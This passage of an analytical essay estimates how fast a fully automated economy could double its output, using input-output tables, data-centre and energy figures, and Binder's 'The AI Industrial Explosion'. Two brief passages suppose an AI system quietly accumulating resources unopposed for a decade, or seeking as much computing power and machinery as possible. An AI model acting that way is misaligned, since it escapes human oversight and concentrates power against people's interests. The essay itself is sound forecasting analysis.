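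But a country might not be able to build all its factories at that speed. Suppose a region has 10,000 construction workers and a factory takes 20,000 worker-months to build. With 1,000 workers on each site, a factory takes 20 months. If one owner hires 4,000 of them, that factory takes five months, but the region still completes six factories a year because the other sites have lost those workers. A government could, however, shorten the wait for permits for every project. Every factory would then open sooner, but once the backlog had cleared, the number completed each year would again depend on workers and equipment.

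Parts cause the same difficulty. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. China or the United States could probably find that many people. But the world's current output of two kinds of precision gearbox would supply only about 500,000 robots a year, so 19 of the 20 factories would lack gearboxes until gearbox makers expanded too.

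### The data-centre build-out

AI companies are now running a crash programme. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, The Next Web, October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so plans for a single year are easier to compare. Those of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 add up to about $740 billion, based on figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). That is only about 0.6 per cent of world output, so the build-out tests what private money can do in a small part of the economy.

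Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, the four companies would add roughly 17 gigawatts if they spent all $740 billion on data centres. The world total could be lower, because some of the money goes on warehouses and other things, or higher, because other companies are building too.

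Carlsmith's central estimate is that matching all of humanity's paid thinking would take 330 gigawatts of today's servers. Adding 17 gigawatts a year, it would take nearly two decades to build that many. The stock of chips could match that capacity around 2029 only if spending keeps rising quickly and each new generation of chips does much more computing per watt.

Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 122 days. It used a former Electrolux factory, according to the investment firm BOND, although OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* quotes a description of the data centre as built from scratch. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that Colossus 2 reached 200 megawatts in six months, while rivals took around 15 months at comparable sites. Other very large sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according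 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The total grows much more slowly when measured in electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). If the doubling takes five years, electricity use grows by about 15 per cent a year, adding some 11 gigawatts of continuous demand annually. The two rates differ partly because better chips do more computing with the same power, and partly because companies are concentrating their chips in a few huge sites.

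The IEA attributes the limits on growth to slow grid connections and to shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Packaging joins processors and memory into a working unit, and power equipment includes the transformers that lower electricity to a usable voltage. The grid is probably the hardest of these to speed up. A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid infrastructure it needs may take five to fifteen (Mercer, 2026, *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*). Some countries also have too little electricity to start with. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's.

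Skilled workers are also scarce, and neighbours object to new data centres. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60 per cent of planned capacity will come online. Companies can get round some of these obstacles by spending more. xAI moved into an existing building because it was faster than putting up a new one. But the number of empty factories with good power lines is limited, and if every company looked for one, most would still have to wait for a grid connection.

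### One product or everything

People who expect little headroom can point to the American total. Output less than doubled in four years, even though the government had an urgent reason to produce as much as possible and millions of people were out of work at the start. This counts against the idea that directing human workers better could raise output tenfold within a few years, although AI managers might avoid some of the hoarding and stoppages that Field describes.

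People who expect a lot of headroom can point to wartime aircraft production. A group that wanted only a few products, such as drones and chips, might increase their output many times over while the world economy grew by a few per cent. The increase would depend on how much industry the group could redirect. In 1942 the American government could stop the sale of cars and order whatever it wanted. An AI system or a company without that authority would have to outbid other customers, and data-centre companies still get transformers late despite spending $740 billion a year. Governments could also use the same methods against a hostile group, and they would start with much more industry to convert.

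Rockoff concludes from Field's work that if American war production was no miracle, only hard work and a great deal of money, the United States could convert its economy again, this time from fossil fuels to renewable energy. It would still be limited by a shortage of workers, as it was towards the end of the war. Aircraft employment peaked in late 1943 and then fell, and the industry kept raising output only by getting more from each person. In all these programmes people had to build the factories and mostly staff them, so none of them shows how fast production could grow if factories could make their own workers.

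## How fast an automated economy could copy itself with today's methods

If machines could do all the work, an economy using present American production methods could double its physical output in about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives this estimate from government statistics on what industries buy from one another, and assumes no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers. The figure applies once the economy has reorganised around making machines, which would take several years.

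### Why workers set the pace today

An economy could build factories faster than its workforce grows, but each new factory would have to take its staff from an old one, much as a bakery with ten ovens and ten bakers gains little from an eleventh oven. Binder says this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, so only a small part of each year's output makes the economy larger.

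Under full automation, the bakery's owner could buy an eleventh oven and a robot to run it. The factories that make ovens and robots could expand in the same way, by buying more machines and robots. Growth would then depend on how much a given stock of equipment can make in a year and how much of that output goes into enlarging the stock. An economy that can manufacture workers can grow by making more of everything it already has, even without new ideas. Economists usually hold that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing, but that conclusion assumes nobody can manufacture workers.

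### What an input-output table records

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much ore, electricity and machinery goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of per cent, according to Binder. Military planners later used it to work out how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

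The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile its most detailed tables, and the latest set describes 2017. The entries are in dollars, but with enough separate industries they track physical quantities fairly closely. Other official tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry owns, and how fast they wear out. Calculating growth requires these figures because a steel mill needs a blast furnace that lasts for decades as well as daily supplies of ore and coal, and doubling steel output means doubling both.

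### An economy with two industries

To see how such a table gives a growth rate, suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, robots supply free labour, and nobody consumes anything.

| To make one unit a year of | Steel used up | Machines worn out | Machines that must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Machines | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 |

The economy makes *s* units of steel and *m* machines a year. All the steel goes into making steel or machines, so *s* = 0.1*s* + 0.4*m*, which gives *s* ≈ 0.44*m*. An economy that makes 100 machines a year therefore makes about 44 units of steel.

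Some of the 100 machines replace worn-out ones, and the rest expand the economy. If the economy grows at a rate *g*, then *m* = 0.05*s* + 0.05*m* + *g*(*s* + *m*). The economy has about 144 machines, one for each unit of yearly output, and about 7 of them wear out each year. That leaves 93 new machines to add to the 144, so *g* is about 0.64 a year. Output doubles in 0.693/0.64 years, or 13 months. After exactly one year it is up by about 90 per cent rather than 64 per cent, because new machines start making more machines immediately.

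If better design halved the number of machines each industry needs in place, the economy would still have 93 machines to spare each year, but only 72 in place. That would double *g* to 1.28, and output would double in six and a half months. Halving the steel in each machine would help much less, raising *g* only to 0.77. In this economy, growth depends far more on how much equipment each industry needs than on how much material it uses.

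In the same example, if each machine needs a human operator and the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, the economy can staff only one or two of the 93 spare machines and would do better to use the steel for something else. If each machine instead needs a robot that costs a tenth as much as a machine, growth slows only from 0.64 to 0.58.

For many industries, the calculation is *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*. Here *x* is the list of every industry's output, *A* is the table of materials used up, *D* is the table of replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* is the table of equipment that must be in place. A computer finds the highest *g* at which all industries can grow together, and the proportions this requires. This is the fastest growth rate an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything it makes. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out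 the theory, or the self-reproduction rate.

### The calculation with 398 industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 American industries. It adds public roads, water systems and power utilities to the equipment that private firms own, because factories depend on them too. The total is about $34 trillion. The table shows the growth rate after adding each complication to the ones above it.

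| Assumption added | Present running hours | Emergency capacity | Running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and oil wells need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before subtracting consumption, output doubles in 1.2 years if plants run at emergency capacity (the most they could sustain in a national emergency) and in nine months if they run nonstop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. Robots could service machines and change tools faster than human crews, but furnaces would still need repairs and hot equipment would still have to cool.

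Running nonstop is a demanding assumption for some industries. The calculation assumes that construction now works a forty-hour week, so excavators and cranes would have to run more than four times as long as they do now. The rates in the table also assume that equipment wears out with age, regardless of how much it is used. If it wore out in proportion to use, the free-labour rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency capacity and 0.09 when running nonstop, too little to change the overall conclusion.

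Replacing workers costs little in this calculation. In the central estimate, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works around the clock. At $70,000 a year for each worker replaced, a server pays for itself in about two and a half weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

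These costs are also among the least certain numbers in the study. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the $30,000 price assumes mass production like that of cars. If robots and computing both cost ten times the central estimate, growth at emergency capacity falls from 0.79 to 0.46 before accounting for the other complications, and the doubling time rises from about eleven months to eighteen. That reduction of two-fifths seems significant, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. Growth would still be many times faster than today's. Computing could cost even more, since the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain is a hundred times his central estimate.

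In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Haircuts, restaurant meals and most other consumer services drop out of the calculation because they aren't needed for production. Robots that can do construction, assembly and machining are therefore enough for this kind of growth, even if services such as childcare are never automated.

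The method is less reliable for such a large change in proportions, because an input-output table assumes that every industry uses the same inputs per dollar of output however large it becomes. That assumption worked well for Leontief's forecast of steel demand, but the forecast looked only five years ahead in an economy that people still ran. Nobody has tested whether it would hold if American machinery makers became sixteen times as large a part of the economy. Some would probably run short of particular parts or suitable sites, while others would gain from larger production runs. Firms would also have strong reasons to change production methods that suited human wages, which could make growth considerably faster.

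### Poorer ores and scarcer oil

A growing economy has to dig up more metal, and miners usually take the richest deposits first. If the copper content of ore falls by half, a mine has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Copper ore averaged about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent now.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that further growth would raise the amount of equipment needed to mine each tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much copper as people have mined in all of history, some 800 million tonnes. Mining each tonne would then take 1.4 times as much equipment as today. It would take twice as much in an economy five times as large as today's, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. By that point, ore grades would be getting close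 to 0.1 per cent copper. Below about that level, the metal no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock, so miners would have to break down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

But copper mining is such a small industry that growth would hardly slow even if the mines needed much more equipment. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed twenty times as much equipment per tonne, growth at emergency capacity would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Manufacturers could also switch many uses to aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. Aluminium motors would have to be about 1.3 times larger for the same power, which is acceptable in most factories. Iron, the metal such an economy would need most, is plentiful. If the economy were ten times as large, mining iron would take only 1.4 times as much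 equipment per tonne.

A rare metal with no good substitute could cause more trouble than its price suggests. Dysprosium, for instance, helps magnets in electric motors keep working at high temperatures. It comes mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much of those as of dysprosium, which is wasteful but possible. Motor makers could use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, although these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

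Oil is harder to replace. People have already extracted about half of the oil that present technology can recover. Building a second copy of today's equipment would use up much of the rest, and there isn't enough for an economy five times as large. If oil and gas wells needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. An economy that ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at about 0.45 at the costs expected for 2030, before allowing for delays. The table of results allows only for a doubling of mining and drilling costs, so the growth rates in its lower rows are probably too high for an economy that has given up fossil fuels. Binder suggests that such an economy would have a doubling time closer to two years than to one.

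### Waiting for factories to open

A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything. This delay matters little in a slow-growing economy, but in one that doubles every year, materials that spend two years on a building site could otherwise have helped to quadruple output.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the effect in an economy with only one industry. Let *k* be the growth rate without delays and *g* the growth rate when everything the economy makes takes τ years to come into use. The equipment starting work today was made τ years ago, when the economy was e^(−*g*τ) times its present size, so *g* = *k*e^(−*g*τ). Since *g* appears on both sides, it has to be found numerically. The table shows some solutions.

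| Delay (τ) | Growth if *k* = 1 | Growth if *k* = 2 | Growth if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Half a year | 0.70 | 1.13 | 1.71 |
| One year | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| Two years | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With a half-year delay, raising *k* from 1 to 4 lifts growth only from 0.70 to about 1.7. The faster an economy grows, the more growth it loses to each month of delay, and this cancels much of the gain. An economy with very productive machines would therefore have a strong reason to build faster, whereas one that doubled every two years could tolerate slow construction.

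The calculation for all 398 industries assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A factory that takes a year to build has an average wait of about six months, because the first concrete is poured a year before opening and the last machines are installed just before it. Longer waits slow growth less than proportionally. If the average wait were two years for building materials and six months for equipment, growth at emergency capacity would be 0.46 instead of 0.79, before any allowance for poorer ores. Output would still double every eighteen months, even though a two-year average wait corresponds to about four years of construction.

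Real projects often wait longer. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that large power transformers take two to four years to arrive and that high-voltage transmission lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, partly because of permits and lawsuits. Binder argues in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that most of the wait for a transformer is time spent in a queue. Making one takes about three months, and enough transformer factories would eliminate the queue.

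That is a fair argument about an economy that has already expanded its transformer industry. It applies less well to the years of expansion, when every new power station needs a transformer and the factories to make them are still under construction. Extra factories also would not help with lawsuits over transmission lines. Part 3's fast case assumes that all regulatory delays disappear, which governments would have to agree to.

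Chips may be the hardest product to speed up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that a project spending less than $30 million can rent chips with almost no wait, but the largest AI projects now depend on new data centres and chip factories that take several years to build. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who works on improving chip yields, cites an industry forecast that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14 per cent a year, which would double it in a little over five years. The writer expects AI to help a lot with finding defects and planning factories, but not enough to transform the pace of the whole industry.

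Data centres take up so little of the fast-growing economy that it could afford to spend many times more on chips. But more spending might not shorten the years it takes to build and tune a chip factory. This would matter less if AI could run well on less advanced chips, which more factories could make. Otherwise, a chip shortage could hold robots back for several years even if steel and machinery were plentiful.

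### How much people would consume

A growth rate of 0.59 requires the economy to reinvest everything, leaving people nothing beyond what production needs. In practice, people would want some of the output. If they took half, growth would fall by about half.

Economists often estimate the split between consumption and investment by asking what a planner who cared about consumption both now and later would choose. The planner's best growth rate is (*g* − ρ)/η, where *g* is the maximum rate, ρ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* match an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.1 a year. At emergency capacity, this gives (0.59 − 0.1)/1.5, or about 0.32, so output doubles every 2.2 years. If the economy runs nonstop, output doubles every 1.2 years.

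Nobody knows the right values. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, and people who thought a war or an AI disaster was likely might be much more impatient than usual. The planner is also fictional. In reality, competing firms and governments would decide how much to reinvest, and a rival that consumed less would soon be larger. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years.

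High consumption can still allow fast growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output could double every 20 months, and consumption would double at the same rate. People who consumed less at first would be better off within a few years.

### The same calculation for other rich countries

The United States might have unusually favourable production methods, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The international tables have only 45 industries each, and these broad industries average efficient and inefficient ones together. This lowers the results somewhat. The American rate, for example, falls from 0.61 to 0.54.

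The rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data are unreliable. Output would double in 1.8 years in Germany and in about a year in France. Ireland's figure is far too high because multinational companies book profits there from factories elsewhere.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on a peculiarity of American statistics. But rich countries buy similar machines from the same suppliers, so their results were unlikely to differ much anyway. The check also leaves out China, which has the world's largest manufacturing industry. Thomas's *U.S. Production* reports that Chinese manufacturers added $4.7 trillion of value in 2024, compared with $2.9 trillion in the United States. China's rate might well be higher, because many of its industries use more labour and less equipment, and an economy that uses less equipment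 can grow faster once labour is cheap.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many restaurant meals and too few machine tools to grow at the maximum rate. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to change that mix.

In a simple model, investors put a fraction *f* of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the self-reproduction rate *g*. If each dollar of yearly output needs *c* dollars of equipment, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after ln(1 + *gc*/*f*)/*g* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* at 0.6 and *c* at 3, this takes about four and a half years if investors contribute 13 per cent of national output, roughly what the United States now invests in buildings and equipment. If they contribute only 0.1 per cent, it takes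 about twelve and a half years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because most of the growth after the first few years comes from the sector's own output.

To catch up with everyone else this way, a company or AI system that started with a small share of the world's resources would need more than a decade in which nobody stopped it or did the same thing with more money.

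The fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries and is used to find the fastest route to the maximum growth rate without reducing anyone's present consumption. It relies on the turnpike theorem. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build machines that make machines and switch to shoe factories near the end, just as a driver on a long journey usually saves time by detouring to a motorway and staying on it until near the destination.

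Machinery and metals can double within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. Utilities first double after 4.3 years if plants keep their current hours, and after 2.4 years if plants run at emergency capacity.

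Building delays and consumption slow this down. At emergency capacity, with a half-year delay and half of output invested, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70 per cent hardly helps, because the machinery industry can't use the extra money any faster.

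Tearing down shops and offices for materials would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and a house contains little that a steel mill needs.

The number of robots in the model passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The model is probably too optimistic about the early years, because it assumes that automated production works well from the first day, when engineers would still be learning how to build the factories. It also divides the economy into only 71 industries, so it doesn't capture shortages of particular parts, such as the shortage of precision gearboxes that Denain and Rivière identified. Gearboxes are a tiny part of the machinery industry.

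On the other hand, the model starts with today's economy. If companies spend the years before full automation building robots, chip plants and power stations, much of the reorganisation may already have happened by then. The data-centre build-out is a small start, but it expands only one of the industries that would have to grow. Several years still seems a reasonable estimate for the first doubling, though it could take longer if the early robots are unreliable.

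### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two simpler ways. The first divides the value of the equipment in American factories by the value of what those factories produce in a year. For 2022, they give $5.4 billion of equipment and $2.6 billion of output, but they clearly mean trillions, since Thomas puts manufacturing output at $2.9 trillion in 2025 on the same value-added measure. At that rate, the factories would take about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as what they already have.

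If equipment produces output worth 48 per cent of its own value each year, and the new equipment also starts producing, the stock grows at a rate of 0.48 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. This is shorter than the time the original equipment would need to produce its own value alone. But some of the output would have to replace worn-out machines, and factories also need mines, power stations and roads, which the calculation leaves out.

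Davidson and Hadshar then make several corrections. Human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making the equipment, and robots would also cost money. They expect running factories round the clock to outweigh these costs. They also expect AI managers to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less. The management factor is the weakest part of this estimate. If the gain were closer to the 12 per cent that Binder expects, the estimate would stay above a year unless factories ran for much longer hours.

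They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder estimates six weeks, mainly because he assumes a price of $30,000.

An economy can't double that fast, for two reasons. The payback calculation values a robot's work at a human wage, which would not last once billions of robots competed for the same jobs. A robot's price also covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory's owner normally recovers that cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double every year, each robot's price has to cover about ten times as much of it. Building the factories quickly would raise the cost further.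 For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then reduce it to about a year because AI would replace the office workers and engineers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method than on the other.

These estimates all come out near a year, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar say that Binder and a colleague suggested comparing equipment with output, and both calculations use official US figures for the value of equipment. If those figures are too low, perhaps because they leave out know-how and land, both estimates will be too short. Recent experience does show that such rapid growth is possible for single products. Output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong, although those industries could draw workers and materials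 from a much larger economy. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double.

### Whether anyone would buy the output

A common objection is that production can't grow much faster than demand. A household that buys a car this year won't want two next year and four the year after. If robots have taken people's jobs, many households won't have the money for even one. As sales levelled off, firms would stop building factories.

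Most customers in a fast-growing economy are other producers. Steelmakers sell to machine makers, who sell to builders of power stations and more steel mills. The two-industry example has no consumers, yet every unit of output has a use. Growth therefore doesn't physically require consumers, but investors still need a reason to pay for it. They normally build a steel mill because they expect somebody will eventually want something made with the steel. If they stopped expecting that, the boom could end in empty factories, as many smaller booms have.

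For the first decade, though, people could easily want everything such an economy made. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. The first doubling would take several years and later ones less, so the economy would need most of a decade to reach that output. He expects that by then machines could also offer things few people can now afford, such as custom-built mansions and personal care at any hour.

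Whether people could pay is a separate problem. Someone who has lost her wages and owns no shares can't buy a robot-built house, however cheap it is. The machines' owners would get the income instead, and might spend it on houses, on more machines or on very little. Governments could tax them and give the money to everyone else, which would keep up demand for ordinary goods. So the objection has some force if a few people own nearly everything and have no use for more, but much less if many people share the income.

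Some buyers would want more output no matter how well off people already were. Governments that feared one another could order weapons and the factories to make them, and each order would give a rival reason to place a larger one. Companies might expand to avoid losing their market to a competitor. An AI system trying to get as much computing power or machinery as possible would itself create demand for its factories' output, although it would have to buy land and materials from people until it could supply its own.

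Each of these depends on someone choosing to grow, which an input-output table can't predict. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objects in an introductory note that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is true of the calculation, which assumes full automation and estimates what the machines could then do. Binder argues separately that an explosion is likely. He expects somebody to allow the robots, because a country that did would be vastly richer within a few years than one that banned them. A worldwide ban would have to hold in every country with the necessary machines, and the reward for breaking it would grow as the technology became cheaper.

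## Faster methods and the physical limits on growth

American firms chose the production methods of 2017 when labour was expensive, borrowing was cheap and every workplace had to suit people. An economy run by robots would have little reason to keep those methods. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the methods change but still assumes no new technology. Its central estimate is that physical output could double every four to eight months, about twice as fast as with the 2017 methods.

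### Factories with no people in them

Robots don't need offices, canteens, car parks or payroll departments. When a mining company buys lunch for its miners, the official tables count the lunch as an input to ore. Binder removes purchases like this, along with the buildings that exist only for workers. He also takes 10 per cent off the cost of factories, vehicles and mobile machinery, which would no longer need toilets or driver's cabs. Removing offices saves the most. If builders work as fast as anyone has yet managed, these cuts raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and shorten the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. Binder trusts this change more than the others, although he admits he guessed how much of the work of lawyers and accountants exists only because firms employ people.

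A fast-growing economy should also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while another does the same work, costs $70 and lasts five. The yearly cost of owning a machine is its wear plus what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5 per cent interest, that is about $8 for the durable machine and $17.50 for the cheap one. An economy that doubles every year would be a billion times larger by the time the durable machine wore out. Money in that economy could earn about 70 per cent a year, so the durable machine would cost $73 a year and the cheap one $63.

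Firms would also buy fewer labour-saving machines. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage. In his model, half of all industries respond by cutting their other equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half of all industries more than double their use of robots and computers. He warns against taking these results too seriously. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, but not to a fall of 92 per cent.

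### Why the economy of 1947 could copy itself faster

If robots had supplied free labour in both years, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Between those years, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment used to make each tonne of steel. A self-copying economy has to reproduce all of that equipment, so it grows more slowly when it needs more of it.

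Suppose an old steel mill has $10 million of equipment and 50 workers, while a new one has $20 million of equipment, five workers and the same output. At $70,000 a worker, the new mill saves $3.15 million a year in wages, which easily justifies the extra $10 million. But at the robot and server prices in Binder's central estimate, machines could replace all 50 workers for about $540,000. With machines in place of workers, the old mill would cost $10.5 million and the new one $20.1 million, so an economy could build nearly two old mills for the price of one new one.

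Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands that trade with one another, because an economy that simply went back to 1947 would have no robots to build and hardly any computers. Only the 2017 island makes robots and computers. The islands can exchange goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity, but each has to do its own construction and business services, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 uses the builders and law firms of 1972. Of 398 industries, Binder found 97 whose products he could compare with those of at least some earlier years, and had a computer choose the cheapest source for each. Most heavy materials came from the oldest economies and most machinery from 1987.

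The table gives the results at emergency capacity, with the fastest demonstrated construction times.

| Changes included | Maximum growth rate a year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| None (methods of 2017) | 0.68 | 12 |
| Nothing built for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus better-run plants, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 |
| Nothing built for human workers, plus older methods for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 |
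| Nothing built for human workers, plus better-run plants, shorter-lived equipment and older methods for all comparable goods | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 |

The longer doubling times have better support. The 7.4-month estimate compares tonnes with tonnes and kilowatt-hours with kilowatt-hours. The fastest results also compare products by inflation-adjusted price, but a lathe from 1987 might not do the same job as a modern lathe with the same adjusted price. These results also depend on estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become if it didn't have to last. The AI model Claude supplied those estimates from general engineering knowledge, and Binder says they aren't based on measurements.

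All the results assume that permits take no time and that the economy reinvests everything. If people consumed as much as the planner in Binder's earlier calculation would choose, the economy would double in about seven to fourteen months instead of four to eight. Binder also didn't recalculate the effect of poorer ores and scarcer oil, though methods from 1947 or 2017 rely heavily on fossil fuels.

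### Little room in efficiency, much in quantity

Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones and could redesign production. Thermodynamics would still limit what they could do, because it sets a minimum energy for making each material from what the ground and air contain. For example, making iron from ore requires separating iron atoms from oxygen atoms, and no invention can do that with less than the energy difference between the ore and the metal.

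The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. A perfect process would therefore make about twice as much metal from the same energy, and that gain would come only once. Some materials have more room for improvement in theory. In copper mining, for instance, crushing the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry requires. But there may be no known way to achieve such savings. Titanium makers still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

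The energy supply leaves far more room. Sunlight brings Earth about 10,000 times as much energy as people use, so their use could double about 13 times before matching it (2¹³ is 8,192). It would reach 5 per cent of the sunlight after about nine doublings. Land is somewhat scarcer. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for about six doublings before people have to build upwards, underground or out at sea.

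At the 3.1 per cent growth that the IMF expects this year, 13 doublings would take about 290 years. At one doubling every eight months, they would take less than nine years if energy use rose in step with output, so an industrial explosion could be enormous but short.

### The energy it takes to build an energy system

Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to deliver as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, even if nothing else limits it, because the energy to make new panels has to come from existing ones. Its output would take at least 6.9 days to double.

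In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the official tables to calculate a payback time of 1.6 years for today's solar electricity, longer than for any other industry he lists. Switching the whole economy from fossil fuels to today's solar panels would cut the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, before accounting for construction delays, so output would double every 17 months instead of every seven. Free energy would raise the rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

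Binder then designs a solar system that takes as little energy to build as possible. Its panels are plastic films, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay on fields. Robots would unroll them on the ground and pin them down with steel staples. Inside the film are two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One absorbs visible light and the other near-infrared. A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts across day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

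Moving the power and storing it for the night cost more than collecting it. The full system includes copper cables, converters that raise the voltage, and aluminium lines, hung on steel towers, that carry the power 1,000 kilometres. Its batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They lose about 45 per cent of the energy put into them, but the ore costs almost nothing. The table gives each part's contribution to the payback time.

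| Part | Days of payback with today's processes | Days at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.4 | 3.4 |

Most of the improvement over present solar farms comes from using less material. An ordinary panel is heavy because it has to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's parts need to last only one year, which is long enough for an economy whose power supply doubles every few months. Even if growth stopped, replacing the whole system every year would take only about 3 per cent of its energy.

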